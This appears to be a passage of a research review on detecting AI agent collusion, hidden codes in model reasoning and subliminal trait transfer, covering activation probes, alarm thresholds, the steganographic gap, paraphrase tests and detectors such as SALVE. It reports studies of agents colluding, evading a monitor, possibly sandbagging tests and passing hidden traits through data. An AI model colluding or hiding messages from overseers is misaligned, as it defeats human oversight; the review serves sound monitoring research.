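The activations did contain information beyond the instruction. In 900 further episodes, every agent given the collusion instruction was also told it could choose whether to take part. A probe trained to separate the agents that joined from those that refused could not rely on the prompt, which was the same for both. The probe had an AUROC of 0.73 when tested on colluders and refusers with the instruction removed.

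Removing the instruction still leaves the agents' own messages, which might have revealed their choices. The score of 0.73 is also modest. As a monitor, this probe caught 19% of attempts at a 1% false positive rate, or 45% after the researchers added more examples of honest agents. Training on more joiners barely helped. The probe's worst false positives came from agents that had worked together honestly in private, so it may respond partly to agreement in general.

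Mohsin and Rahman also tested agents that had no instruction to collude. They trained the goal into the model's weights, using colluders' replies without the instruction that had prompted them. For comparison, they trained another copy on replies from honest agents that had worked together. Both copies then received the same honest prompts in ten new scenarios.

| Groups compared | AUROC of the probe trained with refusers | AUROC of the probe trained on free choices |
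|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, with full prompts | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, with the instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that freely joined and agents that freely refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Agents with a collusive goal in their weights and agents with honest training | 0.995 | 0.928 |

The score of 0.995 is the best evidence that a probe can detect more than an instruction. The probe still scored 0.991 on messages written before any agent in the group had argued for the target in public. But it could have responded to a trace of the colluders' style that the training might have left in the weights. The alarm threshold did not carry over either. It flagged every run with the collusive goal, but also 21% of runs with the honestly trained copy and 28% of runs with the original model.

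The researchers also erased the probe's direction while colluders were writing. The colluders' success rate fell from 41% to 26%, whereas erasing a random direction left it at 43%. So the model seems to use whatever this direction represents, but adding the direction to refusers was not enough to make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the direction represents having a collusive goal that the agent has not refused, but say they did not test this interpretation directly.

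### Collusion without an instruction

Real agents might start colluding without being told to or trained on examples of it. Rose and colleagues tried their methods in a setting where two agents approve or reject each other's work, but a bug prevents them from sending each other enough of it to check properly. They counted a round as collusive if at least one agent colluded, for example by approving work it could not verify. By this measure, 229 of 480 rounds were collusive.

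The best of five methods had an AUROC of 0.73, the next best had 0.64, and the other three had between 0.49 and 0.51. The 480 rounds came from only 48 runs, so they are not independent. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether the agents were colluding or just judging badly. In a second setting, where agents could share solutions on a message board, the AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but only four agents in 1,152 runs posted a solution.

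Mohsin and Rahman's own probe had an AUROC of 0.50 on published episodes from the first setting, while a classifier that only counted words reached 0.89. They explain that the agents discussed the collusion openly in their messages. Rose and colleagues found the collusion spelled out in only two of 229 rounds, but they generated new runs and checked only the agents' justifications and later reflections, which may explain the difference. Either way, there is not yet good evidence that probes trained on instructed collusion can detect uninstructed collusion.

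### From AUROC to an alarm

On NARCBench's six other new tasks, which include code review and news writing, the best method had an average AUROC of 0.72 to 0.93, depending on the model. But Rose and colleagues report that their best method had a recall of only 38% at a 1% false positive rate, so a method with a good AUROC can still miss most cases when few false positives are allowed. When Mohsin and Rahman reran the code with all the tasks pooled, the best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85 and a recall of 17% to 23%.

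Pooling the tasks probably explains part of the lower AUROC. Suppose a colluding group scores 6 in code review and 3 in news writing, while an honest group scores 5 and 2. The AUROC is 1 within each task but 0.75 in the pooled data, because the honest code reviewers outscore the colluding news writers. An overseer who wants one threshold for all tasks needs the pooled figure.

The recall is much lower than the AUROC because, at a 1% false positive rate, a colluding group is detected only if it scores higher than 99% of honest groups. If both sets of scores followed normal curves with the same spread, AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.85 would correspond to recalls of about 12% and 19%.

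Even the figures of 17% to 23% are uncertain, because each model had at most 36 honest runs. One false positive in 36 is already 2.8%, so a measured rate of 1% or less can only mean none at all. The usual method for setting a threshold shows the problem clearly. It ranks the scores of m honest episodes from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

(1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up

where α is the desired false positive rate. With 999 honest episodes and a rate of 1%, this is position 990. A new honest episode is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places among the old ones, and ten of those places are above the threshold. With 36 episodes, the formula asks for position 37, which doesn't exist. At least 99 honest episodes are needed to set a 1% threshold this way.

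The promised rate also failed to hold for reworded prompts. Mohsin and Rahman wrote every instruction in five wordings and always tested the probe on a wording it had not seen in training. Honest agents with a private instruction then scored higher than expected. When the researchers set the threshold using another wording the probe had not seen, the actual rate was 1.0% for a target of 1% and 5.6% for a target of 5%.

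Moving the probe to another task had a similar effect. A threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on the committee task gave 2.5% on code review, and one set for 1% on code review gave 4.0% on the committee task, although the AUROC stayed above 0.96 in both directions. Scores can also fall. When the researchers warned all the agents about the monitor and told the colluders to evade it, recall at the original threshold fell from 87% to 55%. Most of this loss came from a general drop in scores, and resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost recall.

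## How can one test whether a receiver uses the signal?

In the blackjack games with secret signals, a partner that counted the cards itself would have bet the same way as one that read the signals. To find out which it was doing, researchers would have to change the signal, keep everything else the same, and see whether the partner bets differently. Biologists do this when they play a recorded call to an elephant. The wholesaler's staff could do it by swapping "large" for "big" before a message reaches the buyer's agent, then comparing the agent's bids at the same discount.

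### Messages that nobody reads

Researchers met this problem in small neural networks before they met it in language models. These networks start with no language and can learn, by trial and error, to send each other symbols. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of them on a simple game. In each round, both agents saw a new, random table of rewards, exchanged one symbol each, and then acted at the same time. Each agent's reward depended on both actions, so knowing what the other was about to do would help.

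The agents appeared to learn to communicate, because their symbols carried information about their own next actions. The researchers then trained other pairs with a scrambled channel, which replaced every symbol with a random one before the other agent saw it. Nothing an agent sent could now affect anyone, but the symbols were still about as closely related to the sender's actions. The table gives the mutual information between an agent's symbol and its own next action:

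| Training set-up | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal channel | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled channel | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the symbol output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for symbols and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows show why. To act well, a network must group situations by the best action, and it does this in its last hidden layer. The symbol came from the same layer, so it varied with the intended action even when the symbol's output weights were random. When separate networks produced the action and the symbol, most of this relationship disappeared. A language model also computes its words and its decisions in shared layers, so its wording could accidentally reveal its plans in the same way.

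Lowe and colleagues call a message that depends on what the sender sees or does "positive signaling", and a message that changes what the receiver does "positive listening". To measure listening, they gave the receiver each possible message in an otherwise identical situation and recorded how its choices changed:

influence = Σ p(m) Σ p(a|m) log₂ [p(a|m) / p(a)]

Here p(m) is the probability that the sender would choose message m, p(a|m) is the probability that the receiver takes action a after it, and p(a) is the average of p(a|m) over the messages. This is mutual information again, but the researchers set the message themselves, so a shared cause can't produce it. Suppose the buyer's agent makes a low bid 90% of the time after "large" and 10% of the time after "big", with the discount and everything else unchanged. If the two words are equally common, the influence is 0.53 bits.

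In the trained agents, the message had almost no influence on the receiver in 89% of test games with two actions, 98% with four and 99.9% with eight. The receivers had little to gain from using the message, since a separate network could predict the other agent's action about as well from the rewards alone as from the rewards and the message.

### Why simpler tests fail

A test of whether the receiver uses the signal must compare messages with actions within each situation, because a correlation computed over all rounds can miss the receiver's reliance on the message. Suppose one agent always announces truthfully whether it will choose A or B, and the receiver's best reply is to match that choice in half of the rounds and to differ in the other half. A receiver that replies perfectly will choose A half the time after either announcement, so the correlation over all rounds is zero even though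 the receiver relies on the message every time.

Switching the channel off is also an unreliable test. Neural networks often fail on input unlike their training data, so a blank message can worsen the performance of a receiver that got no information from the usual messages. Replacing one ordinary message with another avoids this problem.

Researchers can train one pair of agents with a channel and another pair without one, then compare their rewards. Lowe and colleagues accept a higher reward with the channel as a sign of communication. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of the field, warns that a channel also gives the networks extra capacity, which might help them learn even if they never use the channel to communicate.

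A positive result may also mean little, because under Lowe and colleagues' definition, a receiver that reacts to one message out of a hundred counts as listening. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this "a relatively weak demand" and proposes a stricter version that accounts for how sensitive the receiver is to different messages.

### A working code with an unexpected meaning

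Even when a receiver clearly uses a signal, an observer may be wrong about what the signal means. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated a well-known game with photographs of 463 kinds of object. The sender sees two photographs of different kinds of object, one of them marked as the target, and picks one of 100 symbols. The receiver sees the same photographs in random order and must choose the target. It can do better than 50% only by using the symbol, so a score above 50% is evidence that it does.

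Bouchacourt and Baroni tested whether the agents' symbols stood for kinds of object by replacing the photographs with random noise, which contains no objects. The agents had succeeded every time on new photographs, and they still chose correctly 95% of the time on noise. In a harder version of the game, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, which should have forced the agents to communicate about what the objects were rather than details such as patches of colour. Agents trained on that version chose correctly 87% of the time on noise.

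The researchers also measured which photographs each network represented internally as similar, then correlated these similarities between networks. In the first game, the sender and receiver had a correlation of 0.98, but each correlated only weakly (0.33) with the image-recognition network that supplied their input. For example, the sender represented two photographs of avocados as very different, and a telephone and a cabin in a field as nearly identical. When the researchers swapped which of two noise images was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The symbols apparently described how one image differed from the other, not what either showed.

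An overseer who guesses a code's meaning from ordinary examples could make the same mistake. The overseer can more safely claim that changing the symbol changes the receiver's choice, because that claim doesn't require knowing what the symbol means.

### The steganographic gap

Swapping messages can show that a receiver uses a signal, but not that the signal is hidden from anyone else. For example, the buyer's agent will also change its bid if the staff change the discount, which everybody can read. Anwar and colleagues therefore give the same message to the receiver and to a trusted model they call the Sentinel, which has similar ability but doesn't know the code, and compare the two.

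Their measure relies on usable information, meaning how much a message improves the best result that a particular reader can achieve. Encrypting a report leaves its mutual information with the facts intact for anyone who holds the key, but makes it useless to a reader who doesn't. For each reader,

usable information = score with the message − score without it

and the steganographic gap is

gap = receiver's usable information − comparison model's usable information

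Suppose a model's written reasoning, or trace, raises its own accuracy on a set of questions from 40% to 70%, and raises the comparison model's accuracy from 40% to 50%. The usable information is 30 points for the first model, which is the receiver, and 10 points for the comparison model, so the gap is 20 points. Dividing this gap by the receiver's 30 points gives a normalised gap of two thirds, the share of the receiver's benefit that the comparison model did not get.

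Each gap combines four measured accuracies, so estimating it requires a fairly large sample. With 100 questions and independent errors, the standard error of a gap would be about 10 points, so a gap of 20 points would be barely significant. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 3 points.

The method can detect a code even when the sales agent's adjectives look random, because the buyer can predict the warehouse's state from them and the comparison model cannot. However, the overseer must choose the right question to ask both, and must be able to replay the message to each and observe their responses safely. The effect must also appear during the test, so the method would miss a message that changes behaviour only much later, as might happen if another model were trained on it.

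### Tests with planted codes

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had planted. In the simplest experiment, a language model from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics and other problems. It then answered from its own plain text, while the comparison model was given a version with some words scrambled by a simple letter substitution. When the comparison model was a copy of the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words scrambled to 1 with all words scrambled.

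The gap also depended on the question. When the researchers kept the numbers as digits, which the substitution left unchanged, the comparison model could still solve the problems, so the gap was near zero. But when both readers had to say whether the trace contained a remark about being tested, the gap rose sharply as more words were scrambled.

For a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three models to track a coin through a series of flips. One model reasoned in ordinary words. Another used one codeword for heads and one for tails, and a third had two codewords for each. When two copies of the same model served as receiver and comparison model, the gap was about zero. Otherwise, the comparison model got less from the trace:

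| Receiver | Comparison model | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No codewords | 0.92 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 0.70 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| No codewords | No codewords | 0.01 |

In the third row, the trace raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 points and the comparison model's by 37, so the gap is 1 − 37/52 = 0.29. The second row has a very different gap, even though the comparison model had never learned two of the codewords in either row. Counting unknown words is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how well a reader can use the text.

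When the researchers made the comparison model reason for longer about the two-codeword traces, it worked out the meaning of the codewords more often and the gap shrank. They also trained another model to rewrite the four-codeword traces so that the comparison model could use them and the receiver's answers stayed the same. This nearly closed the gap.

In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while hiding a flaw in a program. They asked both readers which input would trigger the flaw. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000, whichever comparison model they used.

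All of these experiments show that the measure responds to a code that is known to be there. They provide much less evidence about its false positive rate, because the comparisons with no hidden code in the first two experiments mostly involved identical models, which should produce no gap.

### Gaps without a hidden message

A positive gap can arise simply because the comparison model is weaker. Anwar and colleagues prove this with a noisy measurement of a coin flip, which contains no code. A reader who applies a sensible cut-off guesses the coin correctly about 69% of the time, while a reader who always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time, so the gap is about 19 points. They argue that this isn't a flaw in the theory, because the gap correctly indicates that the second reader is unsuitable for the comparison. But an overseer who sees only the gap can't tell whether a poor reader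 or a secret code caused it.

A comparison model that is better at the task can cause the same error. Suppose it scores 60% without the trace and 70% with it, while the receiver goes from 40% to 70%. The two models are equally accurate with the trace, but the gap is 20 points, as in the earlier example, because the comparison model had less to gain. The reverse happened in the loan experiment, where both models were equally accurate with the summary but the untrained one gained twice as much from it, giving a normalised gap of −1. Researchers should therefore report all four accuracies, not only the gap.

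Jargon is harder to rule out. The wholesaler's agent might write notes such as "W3 tight, hold at 4" after seeing thousands of similar notes in training. It would know that W3 is a warehouse and 4 is a discount, but an outside model would not. Anwar and colleagues define a signal as steganographic whenever the gap is positive, so this shorthand would qualify even though the agent's training had never rewarded concealment. The staff could give the comparison model a glossary and repeat the test. If the gap closed, they would know what the notes meant, but not why the agent wrote them that way. The same question applies to the odd wording of some reasoning models.

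Shared training also matters, since a model may find its own style easier to follow than another model's. In the cipher experiment, comparison models based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the receiver's own family could partly read the cipher because of shared habits, or that the newer models' safety training interfered. If safety training interfered, part of the gap would reflect refusals rather than secrecy.

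This makes it hard to choose a comparison model. A close relative of the receiver reduces the effect of style, but it may also understand the code, which would close the gap even if no human could read the message. A distant model is less likely to share a code but more likely to be confused by harmless habits of style. An overseer could check whether the two models are well matched by giving both plain reasoning written by a third model. If the receiver benefits more from that too, at least part of the gap is not due to a private code.

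Anwar and colleagues also point out that prompting may not bring out a model's full ability. Underestimating the comparison model's ability creates false positives, while underestimating the receiver's hides real codes. Their standard set-up makes both models answer without further reasoning, which could penalise a model that needs to reason to work out an abbreviation. A receiver that recognised the test could also underperform on purpose.

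The gap can also be zero when the hidden content matters only in combination with a fact that the test leaves out, or when it concerns a question that the overseer didn't ask. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of questions, some hidden message would leave the gap at zero on all of them. A longer list still helps, because adding questions can only reduce the number of messages that go undetected.

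### Rewording the reasoning

A paraphrase test rewords a model's reasoning and gives the new version to the same model. A good paraphrase should lower accuracy if the model gets useful information from details such as its choice of synonyms or bullet points, but not if it relies only on the ordinary meaning.

The obvious method is to reword each paragraph as the model writes it, so that the model continues from the new version. Anthropic tried this informally in 2025 and found that the procedure itself distracted the model. Asking the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, with no rewording, lowered its accuracy on math problems by 7%.

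Anthropic's main test used training instead. Researchers took 10,000 correct solutions to math problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had another Claude model reword them in a standard style. They trained one copy of the base model on the original solutions and another on the reworded ones. The two copies had very similar accuracy on 1,500 problems. Copies trained on empty reasoning, or on counting from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly, so the content of the reasoning mattered.

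The result is evidence against a large benefit from hidden wording in that model's mathematics. Its strength depends on how much of a possible code the rewording destroyed. The researcher who reported the test assumed, from reading the paraphrases and not from a measurement, that rewording broke at least a fifth of any link between wording and content. Hidden wording would then contribute at most about five times the measured loss, or roughly 7 percentage points, whereas having the reasoning at all added more than 50.

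Anwar and colleagues list several reasons the test could be wrong in either direction. Some codes survive paraphrasing, for instance if the information lies in which ideas the model mentions rather than in its wording. The copy trained on the original solutions may also fail to learn a hidden code, in which case the two copies would perform equally well even though the first model used one.

A loss of accuracy after paraphrasing doesn't prove that there was a code. The paraphrase may have dropped a legitimate step, or its style may have been harder for the base model to learn. Accuracy was slightly lower when the researchers reworded solutions in separate chunks, but those versions were less consistent in style, and the researchers had not removed the ones whose length had changed a lot. Deleting 20% of the words at random lowered accuracy much more, because damaged text is harder to learn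 from, and the drop was about the same for reworded solutions as for the originals.

### Plans that agents did not carry out

Agents can also exchange openly collusive messages without acting on them. *Colosseum* calls this "collusion on paper". In its main experiment, agents divided software jobs among themselves, and two of them had a private channel. The researchers measured talk and action separately. For talk, a language model read the messages and scored them from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (clear and central collusion). For action, they calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more reward it could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. The pair's advantage is

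advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

If the other agents each missed out on 3 points and the pair on 1 point each, the pair's advantage is 2.

Across 19 models, adding the private channel raised the talk score by an average of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by an average of 0.31, but the interval was −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. It rose for 11 of the 19 models. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise for 11 or more models about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose for 15 of the 19.

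The agents might have failed only because others had already taken the best jobs. To check this, the researchers gave first choice to Kimi K2 agents that had instructions to collude. The agents still gained no significant advantage, which suggests that better jobs were available and they didn't take them.

The average may hide differences between models. The researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini on 50 versions of the task instead of ten, and its advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They had picked this model because its first result was high, so they treat the finding as exploratory.

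The increase in talk also needs careful interpretation. In *Colosseum*'s example of collusion without instructions, one agent tells another which job it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates, as cooperative agents should. The researchers compared the scores with those of three people who read 36 of the transcripts. Agreement was fairly good on whether collusion had occurred (a rank correlation of 0.67), but weaker on whether agents were trying to interfere with others' decisions (0.37) or to manipulate them (0.42). The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of secrecy.

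## What does subliminal learning show about unseen signals?

Some messages affect a model only when developers later train it on them. Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's preferences from unrelated output, such as lists of numbers, and called this subliminal learning. Because researchers know that such output can carry information about the teacher's preferences, they can check which inspection methods detect it.

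### Preferences passed on through numbers

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, closely follow Cloud and colleagues' design:

1. Give one copy of a model a trait, for example with a system prompt (a standing instruction) to love owls. This copy is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
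3. Train another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the instruction.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Students of the teacher model that favored owls named owls more than 60% of the time, versus about 12% for the comparison model, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effect also occurs through code and written reasoning. Scientific American reports that teachers that gave malicious answers also passed on this tendency, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

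In one control, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each answer. This destroyed the signal, according to Hadley and Gultepe. The shuffled answers contained the same numbers, so an overseer who only counted how often each number occurred would have missed the signal.

The effect also largely failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. If a cat-loving teacher wrote more nines because cats have nine lives, any capable model could learn from that association. The failure therefore suggests that most of the signal depends on quirks of a particular model.

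### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start with the same weights, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction, never away from it. Madl (2026) summarises the theorem in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*.

The reason is clearest for small changes. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J record how much each output changes when each weight changes. On an unrelated task, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. How far this points towards the teacher depends on

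Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which is a square and so cannot be negative.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls equals a, and its number output equals a + b. Raising a to 1 produces a teacher that prefers owls and has a number output of 1. Training a student to match this output raises both of its weights equally until each reaches 0.5, which gives it half the teacher's preference for owls. If another model's number output is instead b − a, training it on the same data raises b to 0.5 and lowers a to −0.5, so its preference for owls falls.

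Madl repeated one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. Madl trained a teacher network on digits, then trained a student network only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. With one kind of noise, the student then recognised 82.5% of digits. Students whose starting weights differed from the teacher's did no better than chance.

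The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, so the effect may be too small to notice. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. In the owl experiment with a system prompt, the teacher and student have identical weights, so the theorem does not directly apply.

### What inspection found

Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to judge the numbers, and put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it could identify the trait. Hadley and Gultepe report that neither method worked, even with hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt. They also describe the patterns as invisible to human inspection, but give no results from human readers. Training on the same kind of data still changed the student's answers.

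A model that only reads a list of numbers has to work out what is unusual about it, while training does this automatically. Each training step compares the teacher's next token with the student's prediction and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference. When the two models are nearly identical, most of the difference comes from the teacher's trait. A different model would also disagree with the teacher for many unrelated reasons. A student with nearly the same weights as the teacher can therefore learn much more from the numbers than an outside reader can.

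Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, make this precise for teachers with a system prompt. They consider how well the original model predicts the data under every possible prompt. Its expected loss, or prediction error, is

loss(s) = constant + D(teacher's output ‖ model's output with prompt s)

where D is relative entropy. D is zero for the teacher's own prompt, so with unlimited data that prompt gives the lowest loss. In practice researchers have limited data and discard badly formatted answers, so the result is only approximate.

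On number lists from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the average loss was 0.410 with the teacher's prompt and 0.516 with the model's default prompt. If these figures are nats per token, as is usual, the difference is about 0.15 bits per token. An overseer who had the model and knew or correctly guessed both prompts could, in principle, catch half the cases from a few dozen tokens at a 1% false positive rate. Without the model, the overseer doesn't know the cover distribution and cannot calculate either loss.

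Subliminal learning meets three of the four claims from the start. The output has structure, as shown by the difference between its distribution and the model's normal one. The structure depends on the trait, since researchers can change the trait while keeping the number task the same. The student's answers change after training, which shows that it uses the signal. The fourth claim, secrecy, holds against the models that read the data but not against every overseer, as later detectors show.

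Subliminal learning does not require an intention to communicate. The usual system prompt tells the teacher to "imbue your answers with your love" for the animal, which could encourage it to leave traces, but the effect also occurs without any such instruction, when researchers give the teacher its trait by changing its weights or activations.

### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that the signal travels through "entangled" tokens. A language model has far more tokens than internal numbers to represent them with, so it can't adjust every token's probability separately. Making "owl" more likely may also make "087" more likely, and training on "087" may then make "owl" more likely. Zur and colleagues suggested filtering out low-probability tokens as a defence.

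This explanation fits poorly with the shuffling control, because shuffling leaves just as many copies of "087" in the data. Simon Schrodi and colleagues also found that students still acquired the trait when the researchers excluded entangled tokens. They attributed the effect to a small number of "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. For example, an owl-loving teacher might continue a number with 7 where a cat-loving one would write 2, although they agree almost everywhere else. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect disappeared when the student's training skipped these tokens.

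Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but they don't explain why a different digit should make a student like owls. They are also hard for an overseer to use, because finding them requires running teachers with several candidate traits.

Madl's results support entanglement in a different set-up. The teacher favoured one token, such as "seven", and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every other token. The student's probability of writing "seven" still rose from less than 0.0001 to about 0.5. Madl then edited the output layer so that "seven" no longer overlapped with its closest neighbours, and the probability fell below 0.001. A random edit of the same size had no effect.

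This transfer also worked between models that different groups had trained independently, which seems to contradict the need for shared starting weights. But the closest neighbours of "seven" were other number words, such as "eight" and "nine", which overlap in similar ways in many models. The student could also learn from the data that the teacher favoured those words, so the data were related to the trait. When Madl used number lists and a favourite digit, the probability reached only 0.017, so entanglement may explain only a small part of the original effect.

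### Does the student learn a single vector?

Blank and colleagues offer a simpler account. They argue that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In their view, the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher generates.

When the vector was removed from a teacher that still had its prompt, the teacher's students acquired almost none of the preference. Removing the learned vector from a trained student eliminated more than half of its preference, so the vector explains much of the effect but not all. Across 16 animals, the vectors that best changed the original model's preferences also tended to produce the strongest subliminal learning (a correlation of 0.75). For four animals, the vector had no effect on the model and the preference did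 not transfer at all.

Hadley and Gultepe reached a different conclusion about teachers with a system prompt. When they trained only a steering vector on the teacher's numbers, instead of adjusting the student more fully, the preference did not reliably transfer. The same method worked very well when the teacher had a steering vector. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, likewise recovered a close copy of such a teacher's vector from its data.

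The two groups used different models and extracted vectors differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Nief and colleagues found that much of the effect arises at a few tokens, such as the word "Qwen" in the model's default prompt. The disagreement may also arise because a vector added at every token reproduces such a change well in one model and badly in another.

Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student. This made subliminal learning 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another. If the signal relied on meaningful associations, noise should have weakened it, so the result suggests that accidental connections in the weights matter. However, they tried only one version of the test and caution that the result doesn't prove noise is the cause in ordinary models.

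### How fragile is the effect?

Most of these experiments used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was usually strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. With one size of add-on, a student model whose teacher favored wolves named wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% with no system prompt. Before training, it named wolves 9% of the time.

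Blank and colleagues also found no effect when they trained all the weights of three language models. Madl, however, trained all the weights and still got transfer, which conflicts with any claim that subliminal learning needs LoRA in general. That transfer was of a single token's probability rather than a broader preference. The theorem cannot resolve the disagreement, because a change in the right direction may be very small.

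Results for the same model also differ widely. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Meta's Llama 3.1, and Hu and colleagues found very little, but Hadley and Gultepe's Llama students named the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time. Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 examples instead of 10,000 and different training settings, but nobody has shown which difference matters. An overseer who trains a test student and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the data carry no hidden signal.

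Subliminal learning needs so many examples partly because of noise. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a known steering vector and measured how accurately a student recovered it. With the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, the student recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred number lists. It did so much less accurately when it had only the tokens the teacher chose, even after tens of thousands of lists.

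The few hundred lists therefore already identified the trait, but random sampling obscured it. Some parts of the vector barely affect the numbers, so recovering them also magnifies the noise. Chen and colleagues' approximation implies that the error in each part is proportional to

1 / √(λN)

where N is the number of tokens and λ measures how strongly that part affects the teacher's next-token probabilities. If λ is 100 times smaller, the student needs 100 times as many tokens for the same accuracy. A company that can record its teacher's probabilities therefore has a large advantage over an outsider who sees only the text.

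### Detectors for subliminal data

Hu and colleagues built SALVE, a detector that searches for the teacher's prompt. It first finds a "soft prompt", a set of numbers that takes the place of a written system prompt and makes the data as predictable as possible. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words. The answer is often vague, so SALVE generates many possible sentences and keeps those that best predict the data.

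They tried SALVE on number lists from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal:

| Prompt | Average loss | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own prompt | 0.410 | – |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| Found by LARGO, an earlier method that also puts a soft prompt into words | 0.445 | 17 of 20 |
| Found by GBDA, which searches for tokens directly | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
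| Model's default prompt | 0.516 | – |

GBDA's prompts were gibberish but predicted the data much better than the default prompt, so a better fit is not enough to identify a trait. SALVE also recovered the trait from data that had little effect on Llama students, so data can depend on a trait even when training on the data barely changes the student.

The false positive rate is less certain. Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on real preference data, pairs of answers with one marked as better. They selected pairs that would make a model flatter users or behave maliciously, and used random pairs as a control. For almost every model, at least one of three runs on the selected pairs produced a prompt that revealed the trait. Scores on the random pairs were almost always near zero.

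But the scores measured only whether a prompt revealed the trait the researchers had planted. If SALVE had falsely reported a different worrying trait in the random data, the scores would not have counted it as an error. An overseer who doesn't know what to look for would have to investigate such reports. Counting the best of three runs would also give data with no planted trait three chances to trigger a false alarm.

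Hadley and Gultepe tried to detect the trait from the changes that training would make to the original model's activations. For teachers with steering vectors, these changes pointed partly towards the right animal, more clearly in Google's Gemma than in Llama. The method failed for teachers with system prompts. It also required a list of candidate vectors, and Hadley and Gultepe doubt they could have identified the trait without one.

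Another option is to examine the student after training. Madl compared students with a hidden favourite token to 30 students without one, looking for any token whose probability was unusually high. The AUROC was 0.999, and a threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate gave 6.7%. The scan also flagged a student that had learned to agree with users' false claims, but it could not identify this behaviour because no single token represents it. Editing the flagged tokens did not remove the behaviour.

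Madl also tried to predict before training whether a trait would transfer, by checking whether the student's first training step pointed towards the teacher's weights. In the digit network, this test had an AUROC of 0.997 and caught every case of transfer at a 20% false positive rate. For favourite tokens, the AUROC was 0.94 on the language model Pythia-1B but only 0.49 on a Qwen model. At the same false positive rate, the test on Qwen caught 30% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing.

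## Are the strange words of reasoning models and agents a code?

The number lists in subliminal learning look ordinary but carry a signal. Other AI text looks so odd that people have taken it for a secret language. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 use common words in unusual ways when reasoning, and some written reasoning is hard to follow. Groups of agents also develop shorthand that outsiders don't understand.

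### Three explanations for odd reasoning

The odd words may be encoded reasoning, working notes that the model writes in a private notation. They may also be a by-product of training. If developers reward only the final answer, nothing discourages a strange phrase that happened to appear in successful attempts. Or they may be filler. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens lets it compute more, even if the words mean nothing.

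An overseer can try to separate these explanations by editing the reasoning and having the model answer from the edited version:

| Edit | If encoded reasoning | If a by-product | If filler |
|---|---|---|---|
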